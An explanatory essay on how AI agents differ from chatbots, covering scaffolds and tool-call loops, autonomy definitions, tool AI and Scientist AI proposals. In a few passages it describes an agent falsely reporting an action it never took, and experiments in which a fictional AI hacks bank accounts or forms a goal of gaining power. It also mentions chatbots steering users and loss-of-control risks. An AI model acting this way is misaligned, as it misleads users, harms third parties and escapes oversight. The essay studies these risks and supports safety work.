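# Autonomous action in AI agents and how it differs from conversational ability

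## How a language model that writes text comes to carry out tasks

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses and takes successive actions towards a goal, using the results of earlier ones, though the term has several other definitions. Such a system can edit files, send messages or make bookings without a person carrying out the steps. Conversational capability, by contrast, is the ability to produce useful text in reply to a person's messages. The two are easy to confuse because developers build both on the same models and because agents are recent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in its April 2026 essay *Trustworthy agents in practice* that AI models had been broadly available only as chatbots a couple of years earlier.

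A language model by itself produces only text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software converts the input into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for pieces of text. The model then generates more tokens, and software converts those back into text. None of these steps accesses a calendar or a bank account. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own."

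So whenever an agent acts in the world, a second program, called the scaffold, carries out the action based on text that the model wrote. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as "the software scaffolding around a model". The agent's environment is everything it can observe or change through its scaffold, such as files, websites and accounts.

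### One appointment, handled two ways

Suppose a person types into a chat window, "How do I move my dentist appointment?" The model writes a paragraph advising them to ring the practice or use its booking page, have the date to hand, and check whether late changes cost money. The appointment stays at its original time until a person changes it.

Now the person types "Move my dentist appointment" into a system whose scaffold can reach the calendar and the practice's booking service. (The case is imaginary, but it follows the format in Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial for programmers who want to make a calendar assistant.) The goal is that one sentence. The scaffold sends it to the model along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary English and the arguments it takes. The model never receives the code behind a tool. Its first output contains no advice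 at all:

```
{"name": "list_calendar_events",
 "input": {"from": "2026-12-07", "to": "2026-12-11"}}
```

This is a tool call: a structured request, written by the model, for the scaffold to execute. It is still only text. Without a program to look out for it, it would sit on the screen as an odd-looking reply. The scaffold recognises the format, picks out the name and the dates, queries the calendar and adds what comes back to the record of the conversation:

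```
{"events": [{"title": "Dentist",       "start": "2026-12-08T15:00"},
            {"title": "Budget review", "start": "2026-12-11T14:30"}]}
```

Then the scaffold sends everything so far to the model again: request, tool call, result. The model's next choice is to look for free times, so it writes a call to the booking service, which has openings on Thursday at three and Friday at three. Friday collides with the budget review. The model therefore writes:

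```
{"name": "move_booking",
 "input": {"from": "2026-12-08T15:00", "to": "2026-12-10T15:00"}}
```

When the scaffold executes this call, the booking service moves the appointment and returns a confirmation, which the scaffold adds to the record. The model then writes, in an ordinary sentence, that the appointment is now on Thursday at three. Because the sentence contains no tool call, the scaffold stops.

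If another patient had taken the Thursday slot in the meantime, the scaffold would have returned an error message instead of the confirmation, and the model could have tried another day. In Anthropic's tutorial, the calendar rejects a meeting with fifteen guests because it allows only ten. The scaffold returns the error to the model, which ends by offering to split the meeting in two.

That closing message is often the least important part of a run. Bolin points out that in programming, the main output is usually the code that the agent has changed on the user's machine. The message can also report an action that the agent never took. A model could write "I have moved your appointment" without having called the booking service. The appointment would be unchanged, but the user couldn't tell that from the message.

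### The loop

Stripped of detail, the program that moved the appointment looks like this:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the person and stop
    for each tool call in output:
        if permitted(call): result = execute(call)
        else: result = "not allowed"
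        add result to history
```

The model appears only in the third line of the code. A programmer wrote the rest, which is mostly bookkeeping. The model's output, rather than the programmer, determines how many passes the loop makes and which tool is called when. That output depends in turn on the results of earlier calls.

The same program can produce the paragraph of advice. With no tools on the list, the loop ends on its first pass, so a chatbot can be seen as a minimal version of an agent's loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) classifies a one-shot answer this way, as the limiting case in which a system may call its model only once and performs no external action.

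The history grows with every pass, and Codex sends all of it each time. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls could fill it. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter one when it passes a set size. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own programming agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when the history is summarized. A rule given at the start of a session, such as "never book anything before noon", is therefore safer in a permanent file.

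### Memory, scheduled starts and sub-agents

The loop above starts with a person's message, works on one thing at a time, and leaves no history for the next session. Developers have loosened all of these limits, mostly by adding more tools.

Memory is the simplest addition. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model writes tool calls that create, read and edit files in a folder, and the scaffold carries them out like any others. After moving the appointment, the model might save a note that the practice charges for changes within a day, which it would read at the start of the next session. The note changes the model's input without changing the model itself. For large software projects, Anthropic recommends that the model leave a progress log and a checklist for the next session, so that a task can continue beyond a single history.

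An agent can also start a task without a person there to launch it. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code save a prompt that runs on the company's servers at a set time, when another program sends a request, or when something happens in a code repository, even if the user's laptop is shut. One suggested use is a nightly run that labels new bug reports and assigns them to people. Another starts when a monitoring system raises an alarm and ends with a draft fix for an engineer to review. Since nobody may be watching, Anthropic has had to decide what the saved prompt authorises. The prompt sets the assignment but does not count as live consent to particular actions during the run, even though those actions appear under the user's name.

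A sub-agent is another copy of the loop that the model can call as a tool. The model writes a tool call that describes a piece of the work, and the scaffold starts a second run with its own history. In Claude Code, only a summary returns to the first run, which saves space in its context window. Sub-agents also let several pieces of the work run in parallel. They make the work harder to follow, as Anthropic concedes, because a user no longer has a single thread of actions to read.

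### Who fixed the steps

A program can call a language model many times and still not be an agent in the sense used here. *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, Anthropic, December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools run along "predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

A workflow for moving the dentist appointment would always follow the same steps: read the calendar, fetch the free slots, have the model pick one, and send the booking. The model's only choice is the slot. If the practice has no free slots that week, the program can do only what its author planned for that case, and the author may not have planned for it. An agent with the same tools could try the following week, or stop and ask whether a different dentist would do. Both systems can move the appointment without a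 person carrying out any step, but only the agent chooses its own steps. A system can have one of these properties without the other.

The boundary between workflows and agents is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Schluntz and Zhang count as a workflow a pattern in which a central model decides how to break a task into parts and hands them to other models. The central model therefore makes a good many choices, even though a workflow is defined as following a predefined path. It seems better to distinguish the two by how many of the steps a programmer fixed.

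Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, writes that workflows were at their height in 2023 and 2024, when developers used the model as a capable but unreliable component and scripted everything around it. The approach worked well in a demonstration Liu cites, where an iterative loop raised the score of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of programming problems. The newer GPT-4 scored lower when it answered in one attempt. Agents took over as models became better at planning and using tools. Developers still choose between the two partly on cost. Anthropic advises them to use the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound.

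The idea of letting the model choose the steps predates the products. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model both write out its reasoning and produce actions, which researchers had mostly studied separately. It expanded the set of available actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An item from *L*, called a "thought", doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, but it joins the history, where it can guide later output. An item from *A* goes to the environment, which returns an observation. When the model answered questions using Wikipedia, its actions were "search", "lookup" and "finish", so it also decided when to stop.

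In a text game about household chores, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt with actions alone. In a simulated web shop, the figures were 40% and 30%. The method did not help on every task. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, it scored slightly below a model that reasoned without looking anything up. It was also not the first closed loop of this kind, and Yao and colleagues credit an earlier system for robots, Inner Monologue. Researchers disagree about why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) used the same household game and found that OpenAI's models did better with the reasoning placed up front than with reasoning between the actions. Researchers still ran a ReAct agent, now with proper tool calls, in *InfoOrgBench* (November 2026),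 a test of how well agents organise scattered records.

### The same model in two places

The same model can answer the question about the dentist in a chat window and move the appointment when it runs as part of an agent. The difference between the two cases could lie in at least three places.

A model needs a scaffold to carry out tasks because the scaffold supplies its tools. The scaffold also affects how well the model performs. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in different scaffolds on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 57% of them in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30% in one called PI, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Which model is the better agent therefore depends on the scaffold. Part of the explanation is that PI sets no default time limit on commands, so when a command hung, the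 model received no output to respond to.

Gaps that large may not be typical. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. The choice of scaffold shifted average scores by 5 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, and by 39 points for the tenth, a small model that ran on local machines. The study ran each combination of model and scaffold only once per task, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

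The model matters too. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude scored 57% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 11% on the same tasks. Across the study, OpenHands stopped 48 of Kimi's runs early because the model kept repeating an edit command without the new text. Kimi can hold a conversation well, but writing a valid tool call and correcting it after an error is an additional skill that developers train for. Anthropic, for example, has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tools.

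Permissions are the third candidate, and they can change while the model and scaffold stay the same. In Anthropic's products, a user can let Claude read the calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. With a similar setting on the booking tool, the system would find the Thursday slot, write the call to move the appointment, and wait for approval. Its abilities would be unchanged, but the appointment would still be on Tuesday. Two people could then disagree about whether the system can move an appointment by itself, because "can" could refer to its abilities or its permissions.

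## Producing content and executing actions

In short, an agent can act, while a chatbot only talks. Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent?*, a news article on the many uses of the term, starts from roughly this view but quickly meets a difficulty, because chatbots have written code and summarised documents since the early days of ChatGPT, and it isn't clear why those don't count as tasks or actions.

"Acts" is also a very broad word. Tech Brew recounts that in 1996 the researchers Stan Franklin and Art Graesser gathered the definitions of "agent" then in use and condensed them into one, in which an agent senses its environment and acts in it, over time, in pursuit of an agenda. They noted that a thermostat meets this definition. A thermostat uses no language, and few people worry much about its autonomy. The short account therefore needs a narrower sense of acting, but it also has to allow for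 the fact that people often act by talking.

### Saying something and doing something

J. L. Austin, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in lectures at Harvard in 1955 that not every sentence describes something, truly or falsely. An employee who says "I resign" to an employer is resigning, not describing a resignation. The lectures appeared after Austin's death as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962).

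Austin went on to distinguish three acts that a speaker can perform with one sentence. Suppose a dental receptionist tells a patient on the phone, "We close at five." The locutionary act is saying those words with their ordinary meaning. The illocutionary act is what the receptionist does in saying them, which here is warning the patient to hurry. If the patient had asked for a six o'clock slot, the same words would be a refusal. The perlocutionary act is what the receptionist brings about by saying them, such as alarming the patient into calling a taxi. The receptionist has given a warning as soon as the patient understands it, but the perlocutionary act also depends on how the patient responds.

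Some text is an action even without a tool call. A promise obligates the person who makes it. An order from someone in authority changes what the recipient has to do, even if the recipient disobeys. A newspaper that prints an accusation has accused somebody and may have to defend it in court, whatever its readers think of the story.

Austin pointed out that acts performed by speaking need an accepted procedure and a suitable person to carry it out, and that otherwise they misfire. A passer-by can't dismiss an employee by saying "You're fired." The same holds for a chatbot that writes "We will refund you in full." If a shop has put the chatbot on its website to speak for it, the customer may well have a promise. If a user has asked a general-purpose chatbot to play a shopkeeper, nobody has promised anything. The model and the sentence could be identical in both cases, but the arrangement people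 made beforehand about whose words count is different.

A scaffold is a similar arrangement, since it makes text in a certain format count as a command. A human clerk might object to a manager's order, ask a question about it or quietly do nothing, but the scaffold from the dentist example carries out a tool call subject only to the checks that a programmer wrote into it.

### A person with a real chance to refuse

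An output can be defined as content, with respect to a given effect, if that effect happens only through a person who has a real chance to refuse, and as an action otherwise. The definition refers to a given effect because one output usually has several, and a person may be able to refuse some of them but not others.

A person has a real chance to refuse only if they can tell what will happen and have the time and freedom to say no. A "Cancel" button alone doesn't ensure this. This criterion usually gives the same result as the cruder test of whether a program or a person carries out the output, and the awkward cases are those where the results differ.

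Suppose a user asks for a script to free up disk space, pastes it into a command window and runs it without reading it. By the cruder test, the script is content because a person ran it. But a user who can't read code can't tell what there is to refuse, and a user who can read it gave up the chance by not looking. The only extra safeguard compared with a tool call was that a person had to press a key. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a system's answers less the more they use and trust it. The closest Branwen comes to evidence concerns a different group, the people who rate model answers for OpenAI, who easily fall for fluent but wrong text even though checking is their job.

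A web search is an action, even if it seems relatively harmless. The scaffold sends the query immediately, and no person reviews it. Usually the only traces are an entry in the search company's logs and some new text in the model's history. But if the query contains a client's name and medical condition, that information has gone to an outside company and can't be taken back.

An email that the model sends is both an action and content. Its delivery is an action, because the message reaches the recipient's inbox before anyone has a chance to stop it. With respect to what the recipient then does, the email is content, like any letter. Austin's distinction helps here. If a company has authorised the model to accept an offer by email, the acceptance may bind the company once it arrives, and the recipient's cooperation matters only for what follows.

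The hardest case may be a chat reply that persuades somebody to act. If a chatbot convinces a user to stop taking a medicine, the reply is content with respect to stopping the medicine, because the user could have refused. This criterion works less well for emotional effects, because people don't decide whether to be frightened or comforted by what they read. The lawsuits over harm from chatbots concern conversations rather than tool calls. Deception weakens the criterion further. If the chatbot misled the user about the risks, the user could still refuse, but without knowing what the choice really was.

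A tool call awaiting approval is almost the reverse of the pasted script, because a person reads the output and a program carries it out. The call is only a proposal until somebody approves it. After that, it is an action by the cruder test. By the more exact criterion, however, a person stood between the output and its effect, but only if they understood the call and didn't approve it out of habit. It seems fair to call it an action that a person has authorised.

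| Case | Human intermediary | Changed state | Reversibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a user pastes and runs unread | The user, who makes no informed choice | Files and settings on the user's machine | Depends on the code; deleted files may be gone | Content, with a check in name only |
| Web search | None | Search logs and the model's history | Nobody can withdraw the query | Action |
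| Email that the model sends | None before delivery; the recipient afterwards | The recipient's inbox, perhaps the sender's obligations | The sender can correct it but not unsend it | Action up to delivery, content after that |
| Chat reply that persuades someone to act | The reader | The reader's beliefs, then whatever the reader does | Beliefs can change back; deeds may not | Content, unless it deceives the reader |
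| Tool call awaiting approval | The person who approves | Nothing before approval | Complete before approval; then depends on the tool | Proposal, then an authorised action |

Classifying an output as content or an action shows only whether someone else made the final decision before it took effect. It is a poor guide to how much harm the output can do. A search for opening hours is an action, and a script that wipes a disk is content if a person runs it.

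### Whom people hold responsible

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five online experiments that bear on whether people blame an AI less when a human makes the final decision. British and American participants read a fictional report in which a user, Henry Brown, talks to a widely available AI system, and hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank lose millions of dollars. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss and how much each was to blame. They also rated how foreseeable the loss was to each party, and how likely it would have been without that party's contribution.

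In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the loss. Carro and Lagnado's second experiment, with 159 participants, varied how much the AI decided. Brown orders the hacking, asks only for money, or only mentions political ambitions. In the last case, the AI forms the goal of gaining power and chooses hacking to fund it.

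The third experiment, with 160 new participants, swapped the roles. The AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking without help, so the AI only produced content. The average ratings were as follows.

| Scenario | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
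| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When the instruction to hack the bank was explicit, having a human do the hacking made little difference to the AI's ratings. Participants rated the AI 62 as a cause when it hacked on a human's orders and 56 when it ordered a human to hack. They blamed it more when it gave the orders. These ratings came from separate groups of people, and the paper's statistical tests do not compare instructors with executors. The AI's ratings dropped sharply only when the human also came up with the idea of hacking. So participants seem to have cared more about who chose the harmful method than about who carried it out.

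Carro and Lagnado interpret the pattern as an effect of autonomy: people hold an AI more responsible when they see it as deciding for itself. That may be right, but the scenarios don't isolate autonomy. Brown is "a malicious user" when he orders the hacking but has done nothing wrong when he asks for money, so his intentions change along with the AI's freedom. In both the second and third rows of the table, the AI chooses to hack. In the third it also chooses its goal, which gives it considerably more autonomy, yet its ratings are almost the same, so Brown's bad intentions explain the ratings at least as well as the AI's autonomy does.

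Another experiment split the AI into the two parts that any agent has. A language model interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" retrieved the credentials and made the transfers. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the tool significantly higher as a cause than the language model (78 versus 69). When Brown had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 57 and 52, which did not differ significantly. Participants thus gave somewhat more weight to the part that executed the plan than to the part that made it.

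The split also lowered Brown's rating from 51 to 25, although Brown had done the same thing as before. Ratings that can fall by half when a story includes one more component are an unreliable basis for law or policy. Carro and Lagnado found something similar when they added a developer who had either ignored worrying safety test results or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause, and the user's ratings fell while the AI's hardly changed.

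These results come from one imaginary bank robbery, and people may judge a real loss differently. Even so, they are a reason not to use the human-intermediary criterion, which describes what a system did, to decide who is responsible. A company whose chatbot talks a customer into a crime can't expect the public to excuse it because the customer was free to refuse.

### Tool AI

If leaving the final decision to a person is a useful safeguard, developers could try to build powerful AI that always does so. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. Readers debated the idea under the heading *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

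Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore. It has no goal that would give it a reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky called such software a tool, and contrasted it with an agent in terms of two steps, which look roughly like this:

```
step 1, both:    find the action A that scores highest on P, given data D
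step 2, tool:    show the person A, its likely results and the alternatives
step 2, agent:   execute A
```

A tool calculates which action to take just as an agent does, but it shows the result to a person instead of executing it. A programmer can build the tool version as long as the calculation can be separated from the execution. In the agent loop, that means showing each tool call to a person instead of running it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could work this way and that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, probably could too. He thought such a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

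One objection is that a tool needs data, and collecting data is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as given. If it needs more, it can explain what data it needs and why, and perhaps it could have a fixed set of safe actions for collecting it, such as Google queries. Programmers could stop reviewing particular steps once those had proved reliable. This is a sensible way to handle web searches, but it could turn a tool into an agent if people later apply the same reasoning to emails and payments.

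Several commenters doubted that the second step would protect anyone. One joked about a program that works out how to achieve "peace on earth" and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later, only crickets are left. The user stands between the program and the action but doesn't know what the plan will do, much like someone who pastes a script without reading it. Another commenter raised a practical objection: "Tools can be used to build agents."

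Karnofsky had partly anticipated this. He wrote that people might well build agents in a race for power, but that the remedy would then be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. In giving that answer, he no longer relied on the hope that tools would prevail because software naturally works that way.

### Why tools turn into agents

Branwen argues that tools will lose out even if nobody is reckless. Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose a person takes up a share *h* of the time that a process needs, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster. By a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

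1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If a human accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a system takes to make a decision, speeding up the AI can never make the whole system more than 1/*h* times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. A competitor without the overseer has no such limit, so its advantage grows as the AI gets faster.

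The human may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program do most of the playing and picked among its suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Branwen adds that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and saw signs that operational pressure was leading the ones it had to rubber-stamp decisions.

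In these cases, people who ask how to do a task want it done, so an agent that can do it is more useful to them than good instructions.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at and what to try next learns more than one that must take the data it is given. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof: an agent can always report instead of acting, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more.

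This second argument proves less than it seems to, because many of Branwen's "actions" take place inside a computer, such as choosing which part of an image to process or how long to keep calculating. AlphaGo's practice games also changed nothing outside the computer. A system could do all of that and still hand its results to a person who decides what happens next. The trivial proof compares how well the best agent and the best tool perform, but leaves out the damage an agent's mistakes can do. Branwen does cite a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that tools for narrow fields would win out economically despite the advantages of agency.

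The economic argument has held up better. The leading companies put models that the public knew as chatbots into loops with tools, and customers wanted the result. The argument even applies to Google Maps. Enormous numbers of drivers follow its directions, many of them blindly, and their driving changes the traffic that the software then measures. Branwen suggests that it has become a "secret agent". That goes too far by the human-intermediary criterion, since each driver can still ignore the directions. But the residents of a quiet street that fills up with diverted cars never see the directions, so they have no chance to refuse them.

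### Scientist AI

Karnofsky's tool does not execute actions, and a more recent proposal tries to remove goals as well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three pillars of agency: intelligence, "affordances" (the range of things a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness. It argues that people could lose control of a system only if it has all three. The proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals.

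A system without tools can still have goals. In Bengio and colleagues' view, a model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, but developers usually make it goal-directed when they train it on people's approval of its answers. If so, an ordinary chatbot that can only produce content could still tend to steer its users, and it would affect the world partly through what they do.

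Scientist AI would have two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. In symbols, each theory *θ* receives a weight in light of the data *D*,

P(*θ* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *θ*) · P(*θ*)

where P(*θ*), the weight before seeing any data, halves with every extra bit that it takes to write the theory down. To a question *X* with a possible answer *Y*, the system returns a probability averaged over all the theories:

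P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *θ*) · P(*θ* | *D*)

For a well-posed question, this has one correct value, so an ideal system couldn't choose an answer for its consequences. The rule for weighting theories also works against hidden agendas, because a theory that needs ten extra bits to include hidden instructions starts out 1,024 times less likely. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't pursue a plan across them.

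Bengio and colleagues accept that a system's answers affect the world through the people who read them. An election forecast, for example, can shift the election. They propose asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, and having a second copy judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. They also accept that someone could undo the design by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, having a scaffold carry out the answers, and feeding the results into the next question. This is the same loop as in the dentist example, with a different model. They call for technical guardrails, security and law to guard against this, and say that technical measures alone won't be enough.

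A follow-up paper tackles whether training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, derive an upper limit on the probability of that:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by the size of their errors, *R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. With illustrative values of one in a million for *R* and a hundred for *C*, the risk would be at most one in ten thousand. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is modest because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Both are assumptions that need testing, and the result doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety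 of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and said it is now researching "agentic extensions". When the larger system needs to search or use a tool, separate code would do it, and the predictor would check each step. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor forecasts what would follow. The check compares the odds of harm if the system takes the step with the odds if it doesn't, and blocks the step if the difference is too large.

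This may be a better safeguard than approval by a tired employee. But a predictor isn't a person, and by the criterion above everything it lets through is an action. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that reliable in practice, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

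### Can a system stay limited to content?

A particular deployment can limit a model to producing text for people to read, however capable the model is. This happens when a company runs the model on its own servers and gives it no tools. The model can write code for a loop that would let it act, but someone else has to run that code.

Almost anybody can connect a model so that its output is carried out as actions. A user who copies commands from a chat window into a terminal, and copies the results back, is already doing a scaffold's job by hand. A short program can take over the copying, and the company that provides the model may not be able to tell the difference. If anyone can download the model, the company has no say in how it is connected. A model therefore stays limited to producing content only as long as people leave its connections alone, and by Branwen's argument they have a standing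 reason to change them.

Even if nobody connects a model to tools, human review can become a formality. If a firm's staff send every email a model drafts without reading it, the system is nominally limited to producing content, but for most purposes it is an agent. Keeping a system limited to content therefore requires control over who can connect it to other software, as well as people with the time and knowledge to reject its suggestions. The firm has to provide both itself, and a competitor can save money by doing without them.

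## What it means to act without human input

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it means. In *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter from the late 1990s, Wooldridge reports a general consensus that autonomy is central to being an agent, but little agreement beyond that. Even that consensus is weaker than it seems, because researchers use "autonomy" to mean several different things, and a clock that has run untouched for ten years is autonomous in one common sense but not in another.

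### Independence from the designer and from the user

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), gives the best-known definition, which counts something as an agent if one can regard it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program receives and sends strings of bits.

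Russell and Norvig call an agent autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". Their first example is a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer had known about the trip, it could have built in a mechanism to reset the hands. The clock would then show the right time in Australia, but only because the manufacturer had planned for the trip. Their other example is the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If somebody takes the ball away in transit, the beetle still mimes plugging the nest. It evolved to act as if the ball were still there, and it can't learn to do otherwise.

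Neither example involves a person giving orders. Russell and Norvig mention in a footnote that people also call a vehicle autonomous when no human is directly controlling it. They say their own sense of the word is stronger, but it seems to be a different sense. A robot could learn everything it knows from experience and still need permission for every move, while the clock runs without anyone's permission even though it learns nothing.

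The sense in the footnote became the common one. *Intelligent agents*, a survey article by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), describes autonomous systems as operating without the direct intervention of humans or others and having some control over their actions and internal state. Wooldridge's chapter explains this control by comparing agents with the "objects" of ordinary programming, which are bundles of data and procedures. An object controls its own data, but once it makes a procedure public, any other object can trigger it. An agent is supposed to control its behaviour as well as its data.

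The designer sense of autonomy is hard to apply to language models. No developer wrote down how to move a dentist appointment, so the model's knowledge looks like experience. But the model usually stays fixed after training, which makes it more like the beetle. Its history does change during a run. The agent in the dentist example chose Thursday because the calendar had returned a meeting on Friday. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, still uses a later definition from Russell and Norvig, under which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than "its own percepts and learning processes". Under that definition, the dentist agent's autonomy comes mostly from its percepts and little from learning.

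### Thermostats, payroll programs and light switches

Early writers disagreed about whether a definition of "agent" must separate agents from other software. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tested the definitions of their day on a payroll program, which they thought should not qualify. They objected that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. But Russell and Norvig treat a calculator's square-root function as a very simple agent, and they offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

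Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, an autonomous agent must sense its environment, act on it over time and pursue its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for somebody to call it again. A spell checker usually fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as a person types might qualify. The agenda can consist of goals that a designer built in, so a thermostat counts as an agent, as do bacteria.

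The grounds for excluding the payroll program are weaker than they appear. Discussing a definition from IBM, Franklin and Graesser ask what would follow if the program called itself on a certain day of the month. It would then run indefinitely without anyone calling it. Suppose a programmer also adds a line that checks whether last month's payments arrived and resends any that failed. The program's actions now affect what it senses later, so it plausibly meets every condition, even though it is about as independent as before.

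In the chapter, Wooldridge also accepts the thermostat as an agent, and a small Unix program that watched for new email and changed an icon. To distinguish these from more interesting systems, he reserves the term "intelligent agent" for those that respond to changes in a timely way, take the initiative towards their goals, and interact with other agents or people. In their 1995 article, he and Jennings had made those three properties part of the definition of "agent". The thermostat's status changed because Wooldridge moved them to the definition of "intelligent agent".

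Wooldridge and Jennings also discuss a more helpful test from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes people want it to, but the description is useless because people already have a simpler account of how a switch works. The same goes for a thermostat, whose entire decision procedure Wooldridge writes as two rules: if it is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is fine, turn it off. Nobody can write a comparably short rule that predicts what a coding agent will do over the next hour, so describing the agent by its goal and its choices is useful.

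### Scales instead of a boundary

More recent authors often measure how much of an agent something is, which avoids having to exclude the thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions and found some form of autonomy in all of them. They describe it as the "capacity to perform actions without external direction or control" and adapt a scale for self-driving cars to measure it:

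| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the person dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it outside those circumstances |
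| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the autonomy of ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, at A.2, or "partial autonomy". They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and the Go program AlphaGo at A.3, and Waymo's self-driving cars at A.4. The chatbot's rating seems generous for a system that could do nothing outside its chat window, but they count producing content as carrying out a task, and ChatGPT-3.5 writes answers and solves problems by itself. They record its lack of direct effects under a separate dimension, "efficacy".

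More seriously, the scale combines how many tasks a system can do with how closely somebody watches it, though the two can vary independently. A thermostat does one task, which puts it at A.1, but it may run for months without oversight.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use five dimensions of "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the characteristics people associate with agents:

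- environmental interaction: how well it perceives, understands and changes its surroundings
- learning and adaptation: whether it improves and adjusts its behaviour
- autonomy: whether it can operate without external guidance
- goal-directed behaviour: whether it can form, understand and pursue objectives
- temporal coherence: whether its memory, context and intent stay consistent over time

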